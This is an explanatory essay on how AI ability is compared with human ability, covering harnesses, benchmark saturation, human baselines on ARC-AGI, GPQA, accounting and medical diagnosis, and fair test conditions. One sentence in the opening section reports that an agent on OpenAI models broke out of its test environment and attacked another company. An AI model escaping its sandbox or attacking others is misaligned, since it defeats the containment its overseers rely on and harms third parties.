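# Comparing AI with human ability, and telling ability apart from scale of deployment

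## Two claims that are easily confused

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that ChatGPT was already, "in some big sense", "more powerful than any human who has ever lived".

The reason Altman gives for this, in the next sentence, is about users rather than intelligence: hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day, for increasingly important tasks. A small new capability can therefore do a great deal of good, he says, and "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm. (Misalignment is a gap between what a system does and what people want from it.) This argument holds whether the system is brilliant or mediocre. If 300 million people each ask one question a day, and an update spoils one answer in ten thousand, the system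 will give 30,000 spoiled answers a day, even though its results on any test would barely change.

Altman's wording is also narrower than it sounds. He hedges with "in some big sense" and never says which sense he means. He compares a single person with ChatGPT, a whole service running for all its users at once. And "powerful" describes effects, whereas two paragraphs earlier he describes ability, writing of systems that are "smarter than people in many ways". The claim about ability needs different evidence, and so does the stronger claim that AI has reached human-level intelligence. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego defended that stronger claim in *Nature* in 2026. As Erika Johnson of that university describes it, their claim rests on performance in conversation, olympiad problems and the like.

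Even the part about reliance is open to doubt. The German news site heise online, in *Altman*, pointed out that ChatGPT had suffered widespread outages hours earlier and that the world was still standing. A few hours is a short test, since most people can manage that long without electricity too. Still, using something every day is different from being unable to do without it, and "rely" can mean either.

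Altman went further in July 2026, saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed threshold at which AI surpasses humans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). An agent running on OpenAI models had just broken out of its test environment and attacked another company. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was unconvinced. He said the singularity would also require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas this agent was trying to finish a task that people had given it. Jackson was judging AI by its independence, which exam results and user numbers do little to measure.

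### Model, instance, agent and harness

What people call "an AI" has several layers, and a comparison with a person comes out differently depending on the layer.

The central component is a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and puts out text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, divides the training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and when its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, the "weights". This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that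 a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The finished model is stored as a file of numbers.

The file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and gives it an input. An essay from the University of Sydney calls a model between prompts "just a static mathematical object". An instance is one running copy of the model, working on one job. A patient asking about a rash and a programmer hunting for a bug may be using the same model in the same second, through two unconnected instances. (One set of chips can serve many conversations at once, so it is better to picture an instance as a job than as a machine.) A person's skill can't be copied this way. A surgeon takes many years to acquire hers, and it then exists only in her and is unavailable while she sleeps.

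A bare model also cannot do much. It has no memory from one call to the next, and it cannot open a file or visit a web page. It can only produce text requesting such an action, which other software has to carry out. That software is the harness, and a model that acts over many steps with its help is an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, gives the formula engineers commonly use, which is that an agent equals a model plus a harness. Some engineers use a separate word, "scaffold", for the instructions and tool descriptions, but in the broad usage the harness is everything except the model.

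In an agent that fixes bugs, for example, the harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to see a certain file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model proposes a change. The harness makes the change, runs the program's tests and sends back any error messages. This repeats until the job is finished or the harness stops the process.

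Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, says this about its own tests in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. "Claude scored 80%" is shorthand for "Claude, in this harness, with these tools, scored 80%".

A product adds another layer around the model and its harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. OpenAI has replaced the models inside ChatGPT many times, and most users have stayed. So the audience belongs to the product, which Altman was talking about, rather than to the model and harness that have the ability.

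### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Most evidence about ability comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. The simplest kind works like a school exam. It might have 400 questions worth one point each, and the score is the share of right answers.

Marking is more elaborate for agents. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, gives an agent real problem reports from popular software projects written in Python. The agent changes the code, and a program then runs the project's tests. A solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

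An agent may also succeed on one try and fail on the next, so testers often run each task several times, and then they have to choose what to count. Anthropic describes two options. One is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k. The other is the chance that all *k* succeed, written pass^k. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three independent attempts give

- at least one success: $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$
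- three successes out of three: $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$

Both figures describe the same agent. The 98% is relevant to someone who can check the answers and throw away the bad ones, and the 42% is relevant to an airline that lets the agent handle customers' refunds.

The marking can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

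Comparing a model's score with human ability requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Without details of the group and its test conditions, a result of 80% for a model and 70% for "humans" could mean that the model beats specialists, or that it beats students who had ten minutes and no reference books. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any way in which the human test differed from the AI's (for example, if each expert was marked only on questions in their own field). Readers would expect most of these details from any experiment with human subjects, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study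 of 60 language benchmarks, reports that baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

That study is mainly about saturation, the point at which the best systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. The maximum that counts is the one systems can actually reach, which may be below 100% if some of the tasks are broken. Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into a number. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and divide the gap by the standard error of the gap, meaning the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce on a test of that length:

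$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When the gap is tiny compared with the noise, $S$ is close to 1. The paper counts an $S$ of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks qualify.

The ranking of benchmarks is trustworthy, but the count of 29 behind that "nearly half" depends heavily on one modelling choice, the formula for the noise in a score. The usual standard error for a score $s$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. Akhtar and colleagues replace $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few enormous benchmarks don't swamp the comparison. On an invented benchmark with 400 questions, where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their version gives $S \approx 0.86$, well into the high range, while the usual formula gives about 0.05, which they would class as low. In their own sensitivity check, switching between the two versions left the ranking much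 as it was (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

Whether a benchmark is saturated is a separate question from whether models have reached human level. If people average 70% and the leading models score 75%, 82% and 90%, every model is above the human baseline and the benchmark still separates them. If five models all score about 40% on a test where people get 95%, the benchmark barely separates them, though all are far below the human baseline. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. A saturated benchmark may show mastery if the test was a good one, but the test may also have been too short or too shallow to show the differences that remain.

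### Three questions

Benchmarks and baselines can settle only part of what people mean when they say that AI has overtaken humans. There are three questions to keep apart:

1. Does one instance do a given task better than given people?
2. How much can all the instances do together?
3. How much of the world relies on them?

The answer to the first question is individual ability, which tests and experiments can measure. The answer to the second depends on deployment scale, which is determined by chips, running costs and the number of copies at work. Reliance takes two forms. Economic reach covers users, revenue and the share of work a system does. Institutional embedding covers the authority and access organisations give it, and how hard these would be to withdraw. Three cases unrelated to chatbots show how much the answers can differ.

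A calculator app multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, so it is superhuman at that one task. If the copies on a billion phones each did one sum a second, one second of their combined work would equal about 8,000 years of work by a person who does one sum a minute, full time, or about 120,000 a year. Many shops and building sites also depend on calculators. Yet nobody calls a calculator intelligent. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) makes the same observation about search engines and the spreadsheet program Excel, which outdo any individual at a single task but which nobody mistakes for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ).

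The calculator is a problem for Altman's argument. If daily use by hundreds of millions of people makes a thing more powerful than any human who has ever lived, calculators probably met that standard before ChatGPT did. The natural reply is that people bring ChatGPT far more varied and important questions, and his phrase "increasingly important tasks" suggests this. That is a good reply, but it means that the number of users isn't enough to support the claim. Somebody still has to show how well ChatGPT performs on those questions.

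A scholar might understand her subject better than anyone alive, and beat every rival on a fair test, yet have almost no effect on the world. There is only one of her, she works perhaps fifty hours a week, and nobody consults her when making decisions. Her case illustrates the argument that intelligence is not power. If a minister started calling her every morning, her influence would grow immediately, though she would have learned nothing new.

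The last case is a competent but ordinary official whose signature binds millions of people. Many others could do his job as well, and he handles no more paperwork in a day than they would. But when he signs a change to the pension rules, millions of pensions change. Testing his ability would not reveal this power, because it belongs to the post, and his successor's signature will bind just as many people. An AI system with middling scores could hold power in the same way if enough organisations agreed to act on its output.

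## Human level: which people set the standard

A swimmer who covers 100 metres in a minute would beat almost every adult alive and finish last in an Olympic final. Whether that counts as fast depends on who else is in the pool. Anyone who says that an AI system has reached "human level" is also choosing the other swimmers, often without saying so. Five standards are in common use:

- the average adult, from a whole population with no filter for schooling
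- the educated adult, who has at least finished secondary school
- the trained professional, who does such tasks for a living or has a doctorate in the field
- the best living person at the task
- a panel, meaning a group whose successes count together, so that a task counts as solved if one or two members solve it

A panel has no fixed place on the scale from average to best individual, because a group of ordinary people can collectively outscore every member.

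### One score, two verdicts

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. In the second edition, ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work it out and apply it to a new grid.

The average test-taker scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that relays the Foundation's figures. Yet the official leaderboard gives humans 100%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reproduces that entry, which is labelled "Human Panel". According to the comment beside it, at least two people out of about 400 solved each task.

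Land's own AI system scored 72.9% in February 2026, about 13 points above the average test-taker and 27 below the panel. No system can beat the panel, because the panel scored 100%. Land compares the system with the panel and concludes that there is still plenty of room for improvement, but "AI beats humans at ARC-AGI-2" would have been an equally accurate headline. The newer GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also puts it above the average test-taker and below the panel.

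How does a crowd that averages 60% get to 100%? About nine or ten people tried each task. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.4^9 - 9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^8 \approx 99.6\%$$

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a few would still go unsolved. The Foundation left those out of the benchmark, which guaranteed the panel a score of 100%. The measure resembles pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and it overstates people's ability just as pass@k overstates an unreliable agent's.

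*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogy puzzles, shows roughly what a panel scores without that filter. It keeps all 200 tasks, including eight that fewer than two participants solved. Participants averaged 69%, while the panel figure was 96%. One of the eight tasks depends on Kepler's second law, which says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Of the six people who tried it, one knew the law and solved the puzzle, so the two-person rule would have excluded a solvable task.

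Even the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how it is calculated. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, put it at 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes 75% from the benchmark's technical paper and suggests that the large public training set, which is easier than the rest, pulls this figure up. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), counts any look at a task lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who skips a puzzle after six seconds is recorded as having failed it. A model that scored 70% would beat the average person if the average is 62%, but not if it is 75%.

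### ARC-AGI-3 and its median player

The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. Here too the official figure for humans is 100%, because of how the games are chosen. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), ten people try each game, and it qualifies if at least two of them finish every level. Games that fail go back to their designers. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on people to arrive at the 135.

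This rule is lenient. If only one person in five can finish a game, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten players will finish it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which allow a rough estimate for the average participant. Players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and 2 of 14 finished the hardest. The private games, which the Foundation uses to score AI systems, are harder for people too, so the share solved there is probably lower.

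It would be a mistake to set this 42% beside an AI system's score, because the official score depends on efficiency. For each level, the Foundation takes a human baseline of $h$ actions, divides it by the number $a$ that the player needed, and squares the result:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Scores are capped slightly above 100%, and later levels carry more weight. Someone who solves the game but takes twice the baseline number of actions on every level scores 25%, which is less than the 40% scored by someone who matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gives up.

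At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation later changed it to the median, partly because one lucky run could set the standard for a level. The median includes only players who finished the level, so the standard gets stricter as levels get harder and fewer people finish. If all ten players finish, the baseline is the sixth-best of ten. If four finish, it is the third-best, and if only two finish, it is the second-best, as before.

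In *momom2's Shortform*, a reader calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation chose its statistics to get the result it wanted. That charge goes too far, since the Foundation publishes its rules, and picking games that some untrained people can finish is a sensible way to look for things that AI can't yet do. But the reader is right that the 100% comes from the definition, so it can't support a claim about the average person.

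In the more favourable of two test set-ups, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because that baseline leaves out the people who got stuck, it is harder to beat than the average participant, so the comparison understates Astra's lead over ordinary players in those games.

### Ten people in San Francisco

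These baselines come from members of the public who attended a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical paper gives the number of participants as 486, and the later report on the human data gives it as 458. Nobody told them that the test was related to AI. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles, and they varied in age, education, income and job, so they are a better sample than a laboratory's own staff. However, ARC Prize did not control for demographics, San Francisco has far more graduates and programmers than most places, and people with no patience for puzzles may not sign up for such a session.

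Pay also affects the human standard. Participants in ARC-AGI-3 received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved, and the terms for ARC-AGI-2 were similar. Some people responded by rushing through the games, dropping the hard ones and looking for easier ones. The Foundation blamed a misunderstanding of the bonus and excluded their sessions. Excluding them is defensible if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but it probably raises the human average. A developer whose model gave up on hard games would not be allowed to exclude those runs.

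Then there is sample size. Of the 12 people who played a game with the code name tr87, six solved it. What share of all similar people would solve it? For a small sample, a good range comes from the Wilson interval, where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of people and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

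With $\hat p = 0.5$ and $n = 12$, this gives an interval of 25% to 75%. Twelve players are therefore too few to show whether a model that solved tr87 in 60% of its runs is better or worse than these people. The interval is 72% to 100% for the game that all ten players finished, and 4% to 40% for the game that 2 of 14 finished.

Adding more games reduces this uncertainty. For the 145 successes in 342 plays, the interval is roughly 37% to 48%, or somewhat wider, since some of the plays probably came from the same person. But the interval accounts only for random sampling error. Ten thousand more volunteers from the same city would shrink it to almost nothing without reducing the bias from recruiting in one place.

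### Experts

When professionals set the standard, it is often hard to decide which ones to use. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, and GPQA Diamond is a selected subset. Margondai and colleagues report that when researchers built GPQA in 2023, specialists at PhD level scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the specialists themselves recognised. The usual expert figure for GPQA Diamond is about 70%. Current models score well above all three figures. In OpenAI's comparison of six models, including three from its competitor Anthropic and one from Google, scores on GPQA Diamond range from 92.6% to 96.0%.

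So the models beat the typical specialist on these questions whichever baseline is used, though the best specialists may score far above the average of 70%. That average also combines the work of different specialists, with physicists answering physics questions and biologists answering biology questions. A single model reaches 70% across the whole test, which hardly any person would do, so the comparison sets a higher bar for the model than it seems to.

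By contrast, in one medical comparison, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But Margondai and colleagues point out that a medical journal had picked the cases for discussion because they were extremely difficult, and that the physicians were generalists. The physicians were trained professionals, but in practice a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist.

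### Placing a system among people in general

One can ask what share of people an AI system outperforms, rather than comparing it with a single average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes doing this for each of ten mental faculties. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States), who would do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. The paper sets the education requirement because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

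A system above the median on every faculty would match at least half the sample on each one, while a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, so even a 99th-percentile result would need further scrutiny.

Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a research chemist, so a system could be at the 99th percentile of adults in chemistry and still do worse than an ordinary research chemist. Comparing a system with the best living person is harder still, because a random sample of 1,000 adults has only about a 1% chance of including anyone from the top 1 in 100,000 at a given task. The proposal mentions a tougher test, in which the system must equal the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

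Estimating a percentile precisely requires a large sample of people. If a system outperforms 99 people out of 100, the Wilson interval for its true percentile runs from about 95% to 99.8%. If it outperforms 990 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 98.2% and 99.5%. The AI's own result also varies by chance, since the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would use everybody on Earth as the reference. They give each test question a level based on $p$, the share of the world population that would answer it correctly:

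$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

The base $B$ sets how much rarer success becomes with each step up. With $B = 10$ and $p = 1\%$, or $10^{-2}$, the level is 2. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that half of humanity can answer is at 0.3. With some eight billion people alive, a question that only one of them could answer would be at about 9.9. The average person and the best living person therefore both fit on one scale, and a system that reliably answers level-2 questions does what one person in a hundred can do. (The part of the paper that checks the scale against data uses a version of the formula that adds half a level, so there the same question is at 2.5.)

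Romero and colleagues acknowledge that "everybody" includes babies and people with dementia, which makes the world average easier to beat than DeepMind's educated adults. They see the population as a way to fix the units of the scale, much as the freezing point of water does for a thermometer. Researchers can then place particular groups, such as university students, on that scale.

The units also need adjusting for each ability. The team started with levels based on written descriptions of how demanding a question is, then compared them with estimated success rates. Moving up one level made success about 32 times rarer when the difficulty came from the task's length, about 5 times rarer for knowledge, and only 1.6 times rarer for comprehension. Without a correction, "level 4" would mean very different things for different abilities.

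### Asking a language model about humanity

Nobody has given a test to a random sample of the world population, so $p$ has to come from somewhere else. Romero and colleagues start with five collections of human results:

- PISA 2009, an international school test of 15-year-olds in 57 countries
- TIMSS 2003 and 2011, mathematics and science tests for pupils of about 9 to 14
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, mostly taken online by young adults
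- UK Biobank, a British health study in which 168,415 people, mostly middle-aged or older, took a two-minute reasoning test
- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions that 189 residents of the United States and Britain answered

A language model then estimates the success rate for the world population. In one example, the prompt describes the PISA pupils, gives a question about a man's walking speed and states that 19% of the pupils got it right. The model has to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that a random person anywhere would answer correctly, considering age, health, access to education, how much people forget after school and so on. The question would be at level 0.72 based on the pupils' results. It moves to level 1 if the model's estimate for the world is 10%, and to level 1.3 if the estimate is 5%.

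There is no true figure for the world to check this against, so the team tested a smaller jump. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they knew. They also worked out how well one would do without any model, by assuming that the full sample performs exactly like the subgroup. For the two tests where both results are available, the comparison looks like this:

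| Test | Average error, five models | Average error, no model | Correlation, five models | Correlation, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models cut the error by roughly a third to a half. On TIMSS, where the samples come from many countries, three of the five models do worse than no model, and the other two do barely better. All five are worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. This was the easy version of the task, because the subgroup is part of the full sample, so the two rates partly agree by construction.

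Romero and colleagues looked at TIMSS country by country and found two clusters. In one, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the correlation between the models' estimates and the questions' actual difficulty was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, or essentially no relation. The researchers take this as a sign that the method weakens predictably with cultural distance, and they expect better models and data to help. The five English-speaking countries in the first cluster have about 5% of the world's people, so even a predictable decline is a serious weakness in a method for estimating what the whole world can do.

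## Equal conditions: time, tools, attempts and software

A comparison can include the right people and still be unfair, because people and machines can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability. Babies, for example, apparently know that unsupported things fall. When psychologists put on puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Yet babies drop their favourite toys without any sign of worry about where the toys will go, which an observer could mistake for ignorance of gravity. They may drop them only because they have poor control of their hands.

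Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the babies to explain a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance is what someone does when they have to show it. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" and one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin would both lose a mark on a test, but the first knows the past tense of "swim" and has slipped, while the second lacks the knowledge.

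Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to talk, but they might just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

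Firestone wants researchers to treat machines with the same care. Image-recognition programs of the 2010s had to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they couldn't answer "grey and white bars on a swirly background". They confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seemed to show that they saw the world quite differently from people. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance.

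Conversely, giving the machine a human limitation can be just as revealing. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a program mislabel it completely. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several such programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make the programs label a cat as a dog, they now had to alter the picture so much that people who saw it briefly also took it for a dog. In other cases it makes sense to give each side a different task. Psychologists who study reward give rodents water and children stickers, because money would be a poor reward for testing either.

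This reasoning can let a system's defenders blame the test for any failure, but researchers can often check whether the test was at fault. Firestone asks anyone who infers a deep difference from a failure either to run further experiments that allow for such constraints or to argue that the constraints make no relevant difference. Some failures remain after such checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to tell whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. Poor vision couldn't explain this, and neither could a restricted list of answers, because people and machines had the same two labels.

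Human performance needs the same scrutiny as machine performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* objects that critics examine machine performance sceptically but pay little attention to how researchers select and score the humans. It discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. In 2026, when the machine often wins, the neglected question may instead be whether the people lost because of the test conditions.

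### What to match, or at least report

At a minimum, a comparison should state the following for both sides:

- **Time:** how long each side had, and how much work it did in one sitting. People tire, whereas, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, researchers can put an algorithm through many trials without worrying about fatigue.
- **Reference works:** whether the people could look things up, and whether the AI could search the web.
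- **Attempts:** how many tries each side had, and who or what chose the answer that counted.
- **Money:** what the participants earned, what it cost to run the model, and how much each side could spend on the task itself.
- **Instructions:** what each side knew about the scoring, and whether it saw worked examples.
- **Input format:** whether the material came as text, pictures, files or a live situation.
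- **Harness:** which one the model ran in, and whether anyone built it for this particular test.

Some of these conditions can't be made equal. A person can't read 500 pages in a minute, and a language model may have no way to examine a patient's abdomen. Reporting the difference at least lets readers judge which side benefited.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that demands that aren't part of the ability being tested can hide what a model can do. If a grader accepts answers only in an unusual layout, a model that solves the problem but gets the layout wrong will score the same as one that can't solve it. A person who has never used the testing software can also score below their ability.

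### Five tries against one

Attempts are the easiest condition to put into numbers. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, then pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a system has a 30% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$. The increase comes from the extra tries, and the system's ability hasn't changed.

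The 83% is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. In programming, a set of tests can often do this, and in mathematics a proof checker can. Without a way to tell good answers from bad ones, choosing at random among the five brings the success rate back to 30%. With real checkers, the rate falls somewhere between 30% and 83%.

Independence is also a strong assumption. A model that always solves the same 30% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the others will score 30% whether it gets one try or five. Retrying helps most when failures are due to chance.

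Suppose a headline reports 83% for an AI and 60% for people, where the AI had five tries and the people had one. A person with a 60% chance per try would reach 84% with two tries and the same checker, and 99% with five, so the headline would have the wrong winner. Giving the AI five tries is reasonable if the question is what a company can get out of it, since extra attempts by software may be cheap, but not if the question is who is better at the task.

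### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells evaluations to AI developers, published an unusually lopsided comparison in October 2026. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) writes that the company hired 12 accountants, all holding the American CPA licence, with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They worked through four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a business settles its books for the month. In each scenario, they had to find the right figures in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

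The accountants, working without AI, averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped that plan because models working alone already had perfect scores.

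The 20 perfect attempts were repeated runs of only four scenarios, so they are good evidence about those four and weaker evidence about any other. Even if they had been 20 different tasks, the lower bound of the Wilson interval for the success rate would be only 84%.

Mercor also reports a cost of $10.35 for each scoring criterion the accountants met, based on the median American accountant's wage, against $0.21 for Claude. This 49-to-1 ratio reflects accuracy as well as price, because each criterion the accountants missed raises the average cost of those they met. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost would have been about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times Claude's.

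The conditions were hard on the accountants. The scenarios were simplified versions of tasks from a benchmark that Mercor had designed to defeat AI models. The task writers had added realistic requirements that were hard to spot and built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The writers expected only 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, and the participants did slightly better than the forecast for juniors. Unlike accountants in an ordinary job, the participants had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. One of the writers told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

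This reversal was strange because the tasks were designed to make models fail, which should have favoured people. But avoiding the traps required searching files carefully and following detailed instructions exactly, which Barton describes as the skills models are best at. In mid-2024, GPT-4o scored near 0% on the study's tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. People still found the traps difficult after models had learned to handle them.

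Unequal conditions probably don't account for the whole gap, since no accountant matched Claude's 100% in anything close to its time. But the 37% is a poor estimate of how well these people close the books at work, where they know the company and can ask the person who entered a suspicious figure. Mercor also has an interest in Barton's conclusion that benchmarks should move towards tasks that used to be impossible or too expensive for people, because it recruits experts and such benchmarks take many experts to build.

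### Doctors with and without their books

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a medical system, has been compared with doctors twice, and the doctors worked under different rules each time. In the first comparison, 21 generalists averaged about 20%.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the patient's real doctors never ran a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end. A third model then marks the diagnosis.

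The doctors had a median of 12 years of experience, and they worked alone. The researchers barred them from using search engines, AI models and other online sources. This was reasonable because the cases and their solutions are online, but it also kept the doctors from working as they normally would. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them little reason to dwell on any single one. The doctors spent 11.8 minutes on each case and completed an average of 36, which is about seven hours of work per doctor.

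A model that had read the cases during training would also have broken this rule. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on those as on the others. The doctors saw only these 56, while the AI results below cover all 304.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average spending on visits and tests, per case |
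|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, basic instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A larger budget doesn't explain the gap between the AI and the doctors. With basic instructions, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the doctors, which could have seriously confounded the comparison because more tests provide more information. But the budget version spent less than the doctors and still diagnosed four times as many cases correctly.

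The table also shows the effect of software. MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one model play five roles, including a devil's advocate and a cost monitor. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, with larger gains for weaker models. For o3, which was already strong, the rise from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, and the main benefit was cheaper diagnosis.

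The 85.5% in the last row comes from extra attempts. Several simulated panels work on the case independently, and a further panel picks the best diagnosis. With two independent attempts, each 81.9% accurate, and a perfect checker to choose between them, accuracy would reach almost 97%. The real gain was under four points, so either the panels tended to fail on the same cases or the final panel often picked the wrong answer. Each doctor worked alone and had one attempt. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether an AI with the knowledge of many specialties should be compared with a single doctor or with a hospital team. They call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of these cases.

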